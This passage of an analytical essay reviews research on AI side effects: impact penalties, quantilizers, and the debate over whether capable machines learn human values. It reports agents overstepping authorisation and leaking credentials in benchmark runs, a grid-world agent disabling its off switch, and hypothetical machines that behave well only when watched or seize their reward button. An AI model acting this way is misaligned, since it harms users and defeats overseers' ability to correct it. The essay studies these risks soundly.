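Turner and colleagues tested this on five grid worlds. An agent received 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points, in a score it couldn't see, for causing a specified side effect. The table compares their full method, which uses the stepwise baseline, with weaker versions and with relative reachability using the inaction baseline.

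| The agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Decreases only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
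| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted increases. So the table is better evidence for those two choices than for using random goals instead of reachable states.

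The off-switch result is the most relevant to Russell's argument. The agent left its switch alone without uncertainty about human preferences and with no human in its model. But the full method also had a perfect model of its small world and planned nine steps ahead, and a version that learned without such a model disabled the switch. In that test, the agent is switched off unless it acts within two steps, so it could do nothing at first and then disable the switch. Measured one step at a time, disabling the switch immediately therefore made a difference of only 1 to a goal of staying on, whereas a comparison with actually being off gives 250.

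The weight of the penalty, λ, also matters here. Reaching the goal square ends the attempt, so the agent can no longer achieve any of the auxiliary goals. The penalty then equals the scale, and the agent is left with 1 − λ points. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task.

### A larger world

All of these grid worlds had dozens of states, and each contained one possible side effect that the researchers had in mind. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to provide a harder test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which a living cell on a grid survives only if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Small disturbances can spread a long way, and some boards contain spawners that create new cells at random.

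The agent moves around the board, creating and destroying cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The board also has green patterns, which don't affect the agent's reward. To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the green cells at the end with those the board would have had if the agent had done nothing. They say designers must not train an agent on this score, because an agent that learned to protect green cells in particular would not have learned to avoid side effects in general.

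Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which the researchers used as the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learned how well it could pursue this meaningless goal. It then learned its real task, with the penalty in place, for the remaining 3.9 million steps. On one task, the agents trained for an extra million steps.

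The baselines were an agent that used the same learning method without a penalty and one that lost points for every cell that differed from the starting board.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty | Agent penalised for any difference from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building on a quiet board | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward |
| Removing red cells on a quiet board | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |
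| Building on a quiet board with more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, but even less reward |
| Building on a board with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually earned nothing |

On quiet boards, the crude penalty for any difference protected the green cells at least as well as attainable utility preservation did, as one would expect when the agent causes nearly all the change. When spawners also changed the board, the agent with the crude penalty wandered erratically. Attainable utility preservation had its best result there, and its agent even completed more of the task than the agent with no penalty. Turner and colleagues suspect that this method's penalty happened to help the agent learn, but they don't claim to know why.

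The results have some limits. In the main comparison, the researchers tested the agents on the boards they had trained on. Training on more boards tended to increase side effects, though they stayed below those of an agent with no penalty. Adding more auxiliary goals didn't help as it had in the small worlds, which surprised the researchers. With a large enough penalty weight, the agent stopped moving.

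SafeLife is fairly good evidence against a broad version of the uncertainty claim. An agent with no model of preferences avoided most of the damage in two tasks out of four and some of it in the others, without knowing that the researchers were counting green cells. It is much weaker evidence that such a penalty would keep a very capable machine safe. Reducing damage to 39 per cent of the usual level is a useful improvement if the damage is to flower beds, but not if it is lost oxygen. These agents were also too simple to look for ways of having a large effect without triggering the penalty.

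Researchers have since adapted the idea to larger systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied a similar penalty to language-model agents in a text-based adventure game, cutting ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent of steps with no loss of reward. However, its auxiliary scorers measured things like harm and honesty, so the penalty still depended heavily on human values.

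### Choosing among ordinary actions

Another approach doesn't measure change at all. A quantilizer, a design that Cross and colleagues credit to Jessica Taylor's work in 2016, limits how hard the machine optimises. It works as follows:

1. The designers choose a distribution over ordinary actions, such as the ways in which human porters carry boxes across a room.
2. The machine ranks those actions by its objective.
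3. It keeps only the best-scoring fraction of them, q. If q is 0.1, it keeps the top tenth.
4. It picks one of these at random, in the same proportions in which they ordinarily occur.

The appeal of the design is a bound on harm that holds whatever the harm is. Let p(a) be the ordinary probability of an action. The machine takes the actions it keeps with probability p(a)/q and all others with probability 0, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let c(a) be the cost of an action to people, which can be any quantity that is never negative. The expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so it can't rise by more than the same factor:

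expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

The designers don't have to write down c. They don't need to know whether people care about the vase, the carpet or something no designer has thought of, provided that ordinary behaviour does little enough harm to each of them.

Suppose that porters break a £30 vase on 10 trips in 1,000, an average of 30p a trip. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 copies one of the fastest 100 trips at random. If two of those trips broke a vase, it breaks one on 2 per cent of its trips and the average cost is 60p. In the worst case, all ten breakages are among the fastest 100 and the average cost is £3, which equals the bound. With q = 0.01, it copies one of the fastest ten trips, and in the worst case it breaks a vase every time.

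The worst case is plausible in this example because going straight through the vase makes a trip fast. A quantilizer therefore protects poorly against ordinary carelessness. An impact penalty that makes the robot go round the vase does much better. Krakovna and colleagues say that quantilizing helps to prevent side effects but gives no way to measure them.

The bound is more valuable for harms that people almost never cause. No porter has ever knocked down a wall to save time, so the quantilizer never does, however many points it would gain. Suppose that one in a million of the proposals human chemists make for reducing ocean acidity would use up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A machine that picks from the best 1 per cent of proposals would choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. A machine that maximised the objective might choose it every time. No bound applies to that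 machine, because taking the single best action amounts to shrinking q towards zero.

The same factor limits the benefits. If only one in a million ordinary proposals would solve the problem safely, the machine will choose one of those at most once in 10,000 tries. People usually want a very capable machine because it can find things they wouldn't have found, and those are the things a quantilizer is least likely to find.

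The guarantee also weakens when the machine makes many choices in a row. Suppose a disaster takes five steps, and people take each step 1 per cent of the time. They would complete all five by chance about once in ten billion attempts. A machine that quantilizes each step separately, with q at 0.1, can make each step ten times as likely. The whole sequence then becomes 100,000 times as likely, happening about once in 100,000 attempts. The designers can limit the increase to ten times by having the machine choose among complete plans instead of single steps, but then they need to know how often people ordinarily follow each one.

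## Where human judgments enter impact penalties

An impact penalty doesn't refer to anyone's preferences, but before a robot can use it, its designers must decide which features of the world count, how much weight to give each change, which baseline to compare with, and how large to make the penalty. A defender of Russell can reply that people's values enter through these choices, so a penalty that works isn't neutral.

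### Air and vases

The designers could try to avoid the first two choices by counting every change equally, down to single particles. The robot with the box scores 92 points by going through the vase and 89 by going round it. A room of 40 cubic metres holds about 10²⁷ air molecules, and once the robot moves, collisions soon put practically all of them somewhere they wouldn't otherwise have been. A small vase has about 10²⁵ atoms. If 10²⁵ displaced particles make one unit of change, standing still causes no change, going round the vase causes 100 units and going through it causes 101.

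| Penalty per unit | Go through the vase | Go round it | Stand still | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.5 | 39 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | −1 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 1 | −9 | −11 | 0 | Nothing |
| 4 | −312 | −311 | 0 | Nothing |

The robot prefers going round the vase to breaking it only if the penalty is above 3 points per unit, but above about 0.9 it doesn't move at all, so no per-unit penalty makes it carry the box round the vase. If the designers leave the air out of the penalty, 4 points for the vase is enough to make the robot take the detour.

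Leaving the air out of an impact penalty is a judgment about values, though it may seem too obvious to be one. In a microchip factory, stray particles ruin the product, so people would rather lose a vase than disturb the air.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a way to handle changes to the air without any such judgment. Designers could compare probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, instead of two exact worlds. Nobody can predict where a particular molecule will be in a minute, with or without the robot, so the robot hardly changes the probabilities for the air. It does greatly change the vase's chance of staying whole. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had turned this idea into a working method. It would also remove only unpredictable changes from the penalty. The robot's wheels and motor predictably flatten the carpet and warm the room, and somebody still has to decide how much a flattened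 carpet matters compared with a vase.

Better prediction makes the problem worse, because a machine with a powerful physics engine could foresee how its own walking would alter the weather, and the more changes it foresees, the more count against it. Designers can't solve this by making the machine a poor predictor, because it has to foresee side effects to avoid them. According to Lindner and colleagues, it needs a measure that treats a hurricane differently from a slight change in the breeze, and the relevant difference is that people mind hurricanes.

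### A bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed one of the first impact penalties, later argued that no such penalty can work without some information about human preferences. *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose fastest route runs through a shallow pool, where it would kick in a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts. If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can undo this by refilling the bucket. If somebody has balanced the salts for an industrial process, it is hard to undo. If the bucket holds the water from the last bath that a widow's husband took before he died, nobody can undo it.

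Armstrong argues that the robot can't simply avoid the bucket to be safe. A robot that avoided everything that might be an irreversible loss by some conceivable standard would never act, and sometimes kicking the bucket is the right choice.

Turner replied in the comments that his penalty doesn't depend on literal reversibility. Kicking the bucket would change how well the robot could pursue most goals, so the robot would walk around it. Another commenter, Michael Cohen, added that the penalty would be larger for a mixture that is expensive to recreate, because the robot's ability to achieve any goal that needs the mixture would fall by roughly the cost of replacing it. The penalty would then match people's sense of what counts as a large impact without any information about what they prefer.

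Cohen's argument works fairly well for the industrial mixture but not for the bath water, because hardly any randomly chosen goal depends on the bath water's particular molecules. A penalty with no information about people can protect things that are useful for many purposes, but it tends to miss things that matter to one person for private reasons.

Armstrong gives a more extreme example in *simplified preferences needed simplified preferences*. An AI can turn on a green, red or blue light, and its fourth option either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Armstrong imagines a utility function that assigns an astronomical loss to yellow lights. By that standard, starting the war is the low-impact choice. No AI can have a low impact by every possible standard, so somebody has to choose the standards.

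Turner's method gives every auxiliary goal rewards between 0 and 1, so an odd goal, such as one that penalizes yellow lights, can't outweigh the rest. But giving all goals the same range is also a way of weighing them. The random goals in his small grid worlds carried no information about what the designers wanted, but the states they scored did. The designers had described each world in terms of things like crates, people and vases, and had left out the air.

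### Waste, baselines and the size of the penalty

Even when designers agree on which effects to count, they must decide how much each one matters. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses points for each tonne of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction makes 100 points' worth of product with 10 tonnes of toxic waste, and another makes the same amount with 20 tonnes of harmless gas. The toxic reaction scores higher at any penalty per tonne, so the AI chooses it when the penalty is below 10 points and shuts the plant down when the penalty is above 10. The designers can fix this by giving harmless gas a weight of zero, but only if they know which substances harm people.

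The same penalty would discourage the plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free. Amodei and colleagues had remarked that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Designers could choose auxiliary goals for Turner's method that reflect which changes people welcome, but Lindner and colleagues call specifying those values "still an open problem".

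Choosing a baseline also involves human judgment. When doing nothing is dangerous, as in a moving car, Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts write a policy they know to be safe, though this takes time and isn't always possible. To write one, experts must decide which outcomes are acceptable.

The size of the penalty can reflect how much designers distrust the stated objective. Lindner and colleagues compare it to a prior belief that the evidence has to overcome. Choosing the size is also a judgment about people, since the stated objective can only be wrong by comparison with what somebody wants.

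### Supplying the judgments once

All of this supports the information claim, but it doesn't show that the robot needs to know anybody's preferences or be uncertain about them, because the designers can make coarse judgments once, in advance. Before the robot leaves the factory, they could write a short list saying that furniture, ornaments and containers count, air and dust don't, and toxic waste counts a hundred times as heavily as harmless waste. The robot multiplies the changes it expects by these numbers, and so avoids the vase without having any beliefs about its owner.

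A coarse list can work because including too much usually does little harm. A robot that spares every bucket wastes a few seconds on the ones nobody cares about. Armstrong objects to having the robot avoid the bucket anyway, but his objection applies to a robot that respects every conceivable standard, which a short list doesn't require.

Armstrong accepts that the list needs only part of human values. People with very different moral convictions would still agree that a low-impact robot shouldn't smash vases needlessly and can ignore the convection currents in the room. He therefore calls defining what counts "strictly easier" than defining a complete objective that is good for people. But after many failed attempts of his own, he thinks it is much harder than the rest of the problem. A commenter on the post replied that his counterexamples resemble theorems showing that no method can solve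 every conceivable problem, and that engineers get decent results despite those theorems. The two disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable, since the commenter agreed that a formal definition would be necessary to bring the chance of failure below one in a billion.

Krakovna, who designed relative reachability, told AXRP that a useful impact measure that doesn't depend on human values is probably impossible, but she didn't think this mattered much. Designers can put preferences into the description of the world or into the weights. She wasn't certain that this would be easier than teaching a machine human values in general. A separate penalty might have the advantage that people could inspect it and see what it was meant to do.

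Humans may have to supply judgments more than once. Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced system might change its own description of the world to predict better, and the designers would then no longer control how finely it counted changes. A list of ornaments and containers would be of little use if the system no longer described the world in those terms. Coarse weights also can't settle cases where every plan does some harm, such as when a valuable vase stands in the only doorway. When the task conflicts with the penalty, Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the machine should ask its designer. It would then get more information about preferences while running, but only when the coarse judgments weren't enough.

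### Keeping future tasks possible

Two later papers bring impact penalties and Russell's approach closer together. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want other things done in the same place afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. When the robot finishes its task, it therefore receives an extra reward:

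extra reward = β × average over possible future tasks of γᴺ

N is the number of steps the robot would need to complete a future task from the state it has left behind, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant goals worth less, and β sets how much future tasks count. A task that has become impossible contributes 0. While the robot is still working on its current task, it receives a smaller version of the same reward.

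Suppose there are ten possible future tasks, two of them need an intact vase, and each of those two is five steps away. With γ at 0.9, each contributes 0.59, so breaking the vase lowers the average by about 0.12. If β is 30, the robot loses about 3.5 points, which is more than the 3 points it would gain from the shortcut.

Rewarding the robot only for being able to restore the starting state is cruder than using the future-task reward. A robot that has to break eggs for an omelette loses the whole restoration reward at the first egg, so it loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire. Under the future-task reward, it loses more for the fire than for the egg, because the fire rules out far more tasks.

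The basic method also gives the robot a reason to take a customer's sushi away, because tasks involving the sushi become impossible once the customer has eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues correct this by comparing the robot with an imaginary one that does nothing during the current task. The real robot gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the idle one could also have completed it. In worlds without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, a penalty that its designers had justified by intuition. Relative reachability's incentives can therefore be derived from a simple assumption about future tasks.

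The method was tested on small grid worlds. The table shows how often, per attempt, the robot interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, computed exactly, without the idle robot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
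| For future tasks, computed exactly, with the idle robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| For future tasks, estimated by a neural network, with the idle robot | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method passed every test it could run, but larger worlds will require estimates, and the estimated version still caused about a third of the usual damage in the hardest test. The researchers chose the highest β that still let the robot do its job, a simple rule that doesn't use a hidden score.

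Suppose an impact penalty compares the world with how it would be if the robot had been idle from the start. The robot then has a reason to close the front door behind it, but also a reason to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues would prevent it from returning the vase by rewarding it for as long as the vase stays safe. Lindner and colleagues object that collecting rewards after its task is done gives the robot a new reason to resist being switched off.

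### When the true objective comes later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) connects the two approaches directly. In its version of the assistance game, the person says nothing until a random moment and then reveals the true objective completely. The assistant pursues that objective from then on, so the only question is how it should behave beforehand.

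They prove that the best behaviour balances two things. One is the reward the assistant collects in the meantime, averaged over the possible objectives. The other is how well it will be able to pursue whichever objective the person reveals. If the person has the same chance p of speaking at each step, the assistant should act as if its reward in state s were

R′(s) = (1 − p) × average reward in s + p × average of the best achievable future reward from s

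The averages are over the possible objectives, and the assistant discounts later rewards a little more than usual because it may learn the true objective before then. If it never does, only the average reward matters, which agrees with Russell's concession about uncertainty that nothing can resolve.

In the example of the robot whose owner is equally likely to value a vase at +10 or −10, breaking the vase today gains 1 point on average. Leaving it whole keeps an option worth 5 points if the owner later says how he values it. Ignoring the discount, the robot should spare the vase if the chance that he will ever do so is above 20 per cent. The robot then spares the vase because the owner is likely enough to correct it, even though it considers him equally likely to like or dislike the vase.

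The result also gives a meaning to the size of the penalty. Turner and colleagues rewrite the solution as an average reward minus a penalty for lost ability, weighted by p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person speaks at each step. The weight is about 0.01 if that chance is 1 per cent, and 1 if it is 50 per cent. Designers who expect to correct a machine soon should therefore penalise lost ability more heavily.

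Existing penalties match the game's solution only partly, and Turner and colleagues say they haven't derived any of them as a solution to the game. The game's solution rewards the assistant for becoming *more* able to pursue goals, whereas attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses. This difference matters for off switches. In the game, the person's message arrives whatever the assistant does, but a real machine might prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective. Turner and colleagues warn that it may be unwise for a machine to maximise its own abilities in a world it shares with people.

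They also tested an agent with Turner's earlier penalty and random auxiliary goals, revealing the objective after ten steps. It did better than an agent with no penalty on 78 per cent of 1,000 random objectives in the world with the crate, but on only 49 per cent in the world with the pacing person. They didn't know why the results differed. The penalised agent was ahead by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds when the true objective was to finish the task without the side effect, and behind by only 2 and 20 points when the objective was the exact opposite.

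### Is a spread of goals a model of human preferences?

A list of possible goals with a probability for each has the same form as Russell's preference uncertainty. A natural way to test whether the probabilities represent beliefs about people is to ask whether evidence about people would change them.

Krakovna and colleagues give every goal state the same probability. That distribution would be the same in a family's kitchen, whatever the family did, and on an uninhabited planet. Turner's random goals don't depend on people either, and the penalised agent stays almost as ready for an objective as for its opposite. These goals measure how much the robot can still do, without predicting what anyone will ask for. By this test they aren't a model of human preferences, so the penalties remain counterexamples to the uncertainty claim. Krakovna and colleagues do suggest that researchers could learn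 the distribution of future tasks from human feedback, which would start to make it a model of human preferences.

In the assistance game, by contrast, the distribution describes what the designer may want, and the assistant drops it once it learns what the designer does want. A defender of Russell could say that the penalties work because they make a machine behave roughly as an uncertain assistant would. That's plausible, but the uncertainty can belong to the designers. They don't know what they will want next year, so they build a robot that keeps its options open, and the robot doesn't have to represent their uncertainty. Turner and colleagues also admit that the right distribution is "hard to specify", and they see existing penalties as fairly insensitive to it, though they haven't proved this.

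### What knowing preferences adds

The recommender that starts at a value of 16 shows where knowledge of preferences is most useful. With diversity and well-being frozen it stays at 16, but under Proposition 5 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell it reaches 20 in two steps, because a person names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity each time. In this example, an attribute's sensitivity (the value gained per unit of the limit used up) is 1 divided by twice its level, and the table gives it in brackets:

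| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (0.50) | 1 (0.50) | 7 (0.07) | 7 (0.07) | 16 |
| After the person names revenue and diversity | 5 (0.10) | 1 (0.50) | 5 (0.10) | 7 (0.07) | 18 |
| After she names engagement and well-being | 5 (0.10) | 5 (0.10) | 5 (0.10) | 5 (0.10) | 20 |

Once all the sensitivities are equal, no trade between attributes helps. In general, the process is sure to end at the best state only if people's value has no increasing returns and the limit has a suitably regular shape. Otherwise it could stop at a state that is better than its neighbours but not the best.

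If the person didn't know which attributes mattered most and named pairs at random, she would lose time but do no damage. Of the six possible pairs at the start, four raise the value to 18 and two leave it at 16, and no later pair can lower it. So the system is harmless because it holds everything else fixed, and her knowledge of the sensitivities only makes it more useful.

She does have to weigh the two named attributes against each other reasonably well. If she counts revenue twice as heavily as diversity, the first step still raises the value to 17.5. That step leaves people worse off than at the start only if she counts revenue more than seven times as heavily.

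Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not prevent the person from changing its objective. If a machine could estimate the sensitivities itself, she would not have to choose each new pair. This is a good reason to teach machines about preferences even when an impact penalty already keeps them from doing harm.

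## Whether a capable machine would know better anyway

Some critics of *Human Compatible* think that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would already know that breaking a vase matters and disturbing the air doesn't, so its designers wouldn't have to tell it. They think Russell's examples describe a stupid machine.

Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019) discusses Russell's example of a climate control system that has to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and whose solution is to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell doubts that a machine could be so good at planning and still lack common sense. She argues that human intelligence is "a strongly integrated system" and that nobody can easily separate its emotions, desires and sense of self from the rest. If people ever build a generally intelligent machine, which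 she expected to take decades or centuries, she thinks its objectives will develop along with its other abilities as it lives in human society, rather than being inserted from outside. Its common sense, values and social judgment will then temper how it pursues those objectives.

Mitchell suspects that even our apparent weaknesses are part of general intelligence. She cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would add fast. He answered "perhaps not", since people can't use their own neurons to add up a grocery bill either. She concedes she can't prove her view.

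In *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a review for Nature, David Leslie (2019) objects to Russell's definition of intelligence, which covers only skill at achieving objectives. Leslie thinks Russell comes close to admitting that intelligence involves more than that. He sees little intelligence in a robot that cooks the family's cat, or in a system that gives everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer faster.

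The objection that a capable machine would know better is partly about what "intelligence" means. If intelligence includes good judgment, a system that uses up the oxygen to save the oceans isn't intelligent, but it would still suffocate people. Russell's argument requires only a machine that is very good at chemistry and planning and has the wrong objective. Mitchell asks the harder question of whether such a machine could exist.

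### Knowing that people mind

The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a similar objection, that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell accepts that the machine may well understand those problems. But he argues that because people left them out of its objective, "they are none of its concern."

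Suppose the delivery robot in the courtyard is 99 per cent sure that the caretaker minds about his flowers. The courtyard route still scores 69 and the corridor 60, because his feelings aren't part of the score. What the robot knows about him affects its choice only if he might do something that changes the score. If there is an even chance that he will see the robot and hold it up for a minute, the courtyard's expected score falls to 39, so the robot takes the corridor. When he goes to lunch, it drives over the flowers. Understanding the caretaker better helps this robot predict when it can do so without being stopped.

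The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made a similar point in its 2017 technical agenda. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this hasn't led them to decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

Russell's reply to Brooks is true by definition, as he says himself, but only of a machine that pursues a fixed objective, and Mitchell denies that a general intelligence would work that way. Russell also argues that becoming a better driver won't make a self-driving car refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. That is a good argument about driving, but it doesn't establish what would happen to a machine that acquired its goals and knowledge together from human culture.

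Mitchell's argument also has a gap. Confidence tricksters know what their victims would mind and cheat them anyway, so even in humans, understanding people doesn't guarantee caring about them. Her argument requires a machine to learn to care about people as it learns to understand them. In 2019 neither side had much to test this on.

### Values learned from text

A language model learns to predict the next word from a very large amount of human writing, and its developers usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers. If someone asks it whether a robot should smash a vase to save three seconds, it will normally answer no, even though nobody gave it a list of things to protect. This bears directly on Russell's premise that designers can't list everything people care about.

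Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described the same difficulty in 2007. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a device that produces whatever outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks it to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. In Russell's terms, the objective includes her distance from the building but omits the variable of whether she lives. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

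In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made part of this problem look easier than MIRI expected. He distinguished between a machine that understands what people value, an explicit function that designers can use to judge how good any outcome is, and a machine that cares about maximising that function. A machine that only understands isn't enough for designers, because it might lie or stay silent.

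Barnett claimed progress only on the explicit function. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said. He expected designers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was bad and trust its answers about as much as an average person's.

Barnett quotes a 2017 talk by MIRI researcher Nate Soares to show that MIRI had expected otherwise. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, because Mickey had left out other things he cared about. Soares had also warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would do what it was programmed to do, which might match its makers' intentions poorly. Barnett doesn't expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at filling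 a cauldron.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people approve of. His argument was about getting human values into a machine's preferences, and he thinks the complexity of those values makes an already unreliable process more dangerous. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which help but don't solve the main problem. Barnett answered that he had already made that point, and that his claim was about the explicit function, which he thought MIRI had also expected to be hard.

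One defender of MIRI's view then argued that preferences are harder to instil than beliefs, because a machine that is wrong about physics fails at many tasks and so gets corrected, whereas a machine with bad values can still do physics well. A critic replied that developers control the training and can penalise bad conduct as readily as false predictions. That is a fair reply for conduct the developers can see and judge, but it is weaker for a machine that behaves well because it expects them to be watching, since training gives it no reason to change.

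Yudkowsky also denied that anyone could simply connect an explicit value function to a machine. He argued that the function has to exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and that a machine that learns what controls its score may drug the person or seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic, saying that checking a plan is usually easier than producing one and that people can check plans with the help of tools that have no goals of their own.

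### What is left of the premise about listing

Russell's premise is still literally true, since designers can't list everything people value. But they may no longer need to. A designer could write a short objective that subtracts points whenever a language model predicts that people would object to a plan. That objective is fixed, but it covers vases, oxygen and mothers indirectly. It also relies on the kind of learning from human behaviour that Russell recommends, since he counts what people write and make as behaviour. So language models weaken his argument that fixed objectives must leave things out, but support his view that machines can learn what people value.

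The short objective would have to be accurate even for very unusual plans. Suppose the model is good at judging people's reactions, and wrongly passes only one harmful plan in 10,000. A person who thinks up ten harmful plans will almost never find one that passes, but a machine that searches through a million such plans will find about a hundred. If harm makes the task easier, the machine will choose one of them. Barnett's proposed standard, "about as good as humans", may therefore suit an assistant but not a powerful optimiser.

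The model can also judge only what it is told. If the plan reads "carry the box straight across the room" and doesn't mention the vase, the model has no reason to object. The vase is now missing from the description of the plan instead of the objective, and somebody or something still has to get that description right.

### Agents that do more than people asked

Developers now connect language models to tools so that the models can run commands, edit files and click through websites. Their behavior shows whether what a model has learned about people affects what it does. Users rarely list everything they don't want, and agents have deleted records or wiped databases in real incidents.

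*SNARE* (2026) measured how often coding agents overstep when nobody is trying to mislead them. It used scenarios built from 24 patterns of overreach and tested four agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, with five models each and 500 runs per combination. The scoring looked for telltale actions and unrequested changes to files. In 19.51 per cent of runs, the agent took an unauthorised action alongside the task. In one illustration, a simple data migration, all four agents leaked production credentials. Because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, the rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

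An earlier benchmark, *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), tested four agent products and six models on 500 scenarios, in roughly 7,500 runs. When the prompt stated what the user had authorised, Anthropic's Claude Code had an overreach rate of 0.0 per cent. When the researchers removed that statement, the rate rose to 17.1 per cent. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that the agent was matching a sentence about its limits instead of working them out from the task.

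*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests the same weakness in agents that run computer systems. The rule stays fixed but the instruction leaves something out, so the agent has to decide whether to act, what to act on, and how far to go. The tasks are easy to finish but hard to finish safely, and the scoring rewards staying within scope.

In each of these cases, the model may not have known that people would mind, it may have known and acted anyway, or it may have been unsure and failed to ask. Counting unauthorised actions, as *SNARE* does, can't show which of these happened, since a deleted file looks the same whichever it was.

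The Claude Code result narrows the possible explanations a little. The agent doesn't seem to have been defiant, since a defiant agent would probably have overstepped at least occasionally even with the limits stated. It also didn't fully understand what the user wanted, or it wouldn't have needed the limits stated. It may not have known the limits, or it may have been unsure and assumed that anything not prohibited was allowed. It may also have been able to name the limits if asked, but acted on them only when they were in the prompt. In that case it would resemble Russell's machine, which spares only what its instructions mention.

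*SEAM* (2026) comes closer to separating knowledge from action, because its researchers also asked the agents for a judgment. They tested agents that operate a computer through its screens, using pairs of nearly identical tasks, one harmful and one harmless. For each configuration they asked about 900 tasks and compared the answers with what the agent had done.

The agents judged poorly without a written reasoning step. They answered "stop" on 62 to 73 per cent of the harmful tasks, but also on 38 to 44 per cent of the harmless ones. If harmful and harmless tasks are equally common, only about three in five "stop" answers are right. This supports the explanation that the models often don't know, or at least can't reliably tell, which tasks are harmful.

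Agents also stop less often when they read the important fact earlier in the task, as when an email says that a guest is allergic to nuts and the agent later reaches the page where it orders the cake. When the fact was on the record in front of them, agents answered "stop" on 29 to 45 per cent of harmful tasks and went ahead with harmful actions 17 to 27 percentage points less often. When they had read it in an email several screens earlier, they answered "stop" on only 2 to 14 per cent. The knowledge that nuts can kill an allergic person is presumably in the model either way, but the model fails to connect it with this order at the moment of confirming it.

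When agents reasoned in writing, they did put the facts together, and some still confirmed the harmful action. This is the best evidence for the explanation that a model knows about the harm and acts anyway, and it counts against the idea that understanding brings restraint. It isn't conclusive because, as the researchers point out, a model's written reasoning may not drive its action. The harm may also have counted in the decision but been outweighed by the instruction to finish the task. Two agents made specifically for operating computers almost never mentioned the harm in their own text.

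The evidence suggests that the models know a great deal about what people mind in general but often miss how it applies to a particular case, and sometimes go ahead even when they notice. Mitchell is right that a capable system learns common sense from human culture, but so far that common sense doesn't reliably govern what these systems do.

### Whether asking would help

A model that is unsure could ask, and earlier examples showed how useful asking can be. In the 7,500-run benchmark, agents took unrequested actions at substantially higher rates in frameworks that let them act freely, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, than in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. This fits the explanation that agents take unrequested actions because they fail to ask. But the frameworks may differ in other ways, and one that makes every agent pause doesn't need the model to recognise its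 own uncertainty.

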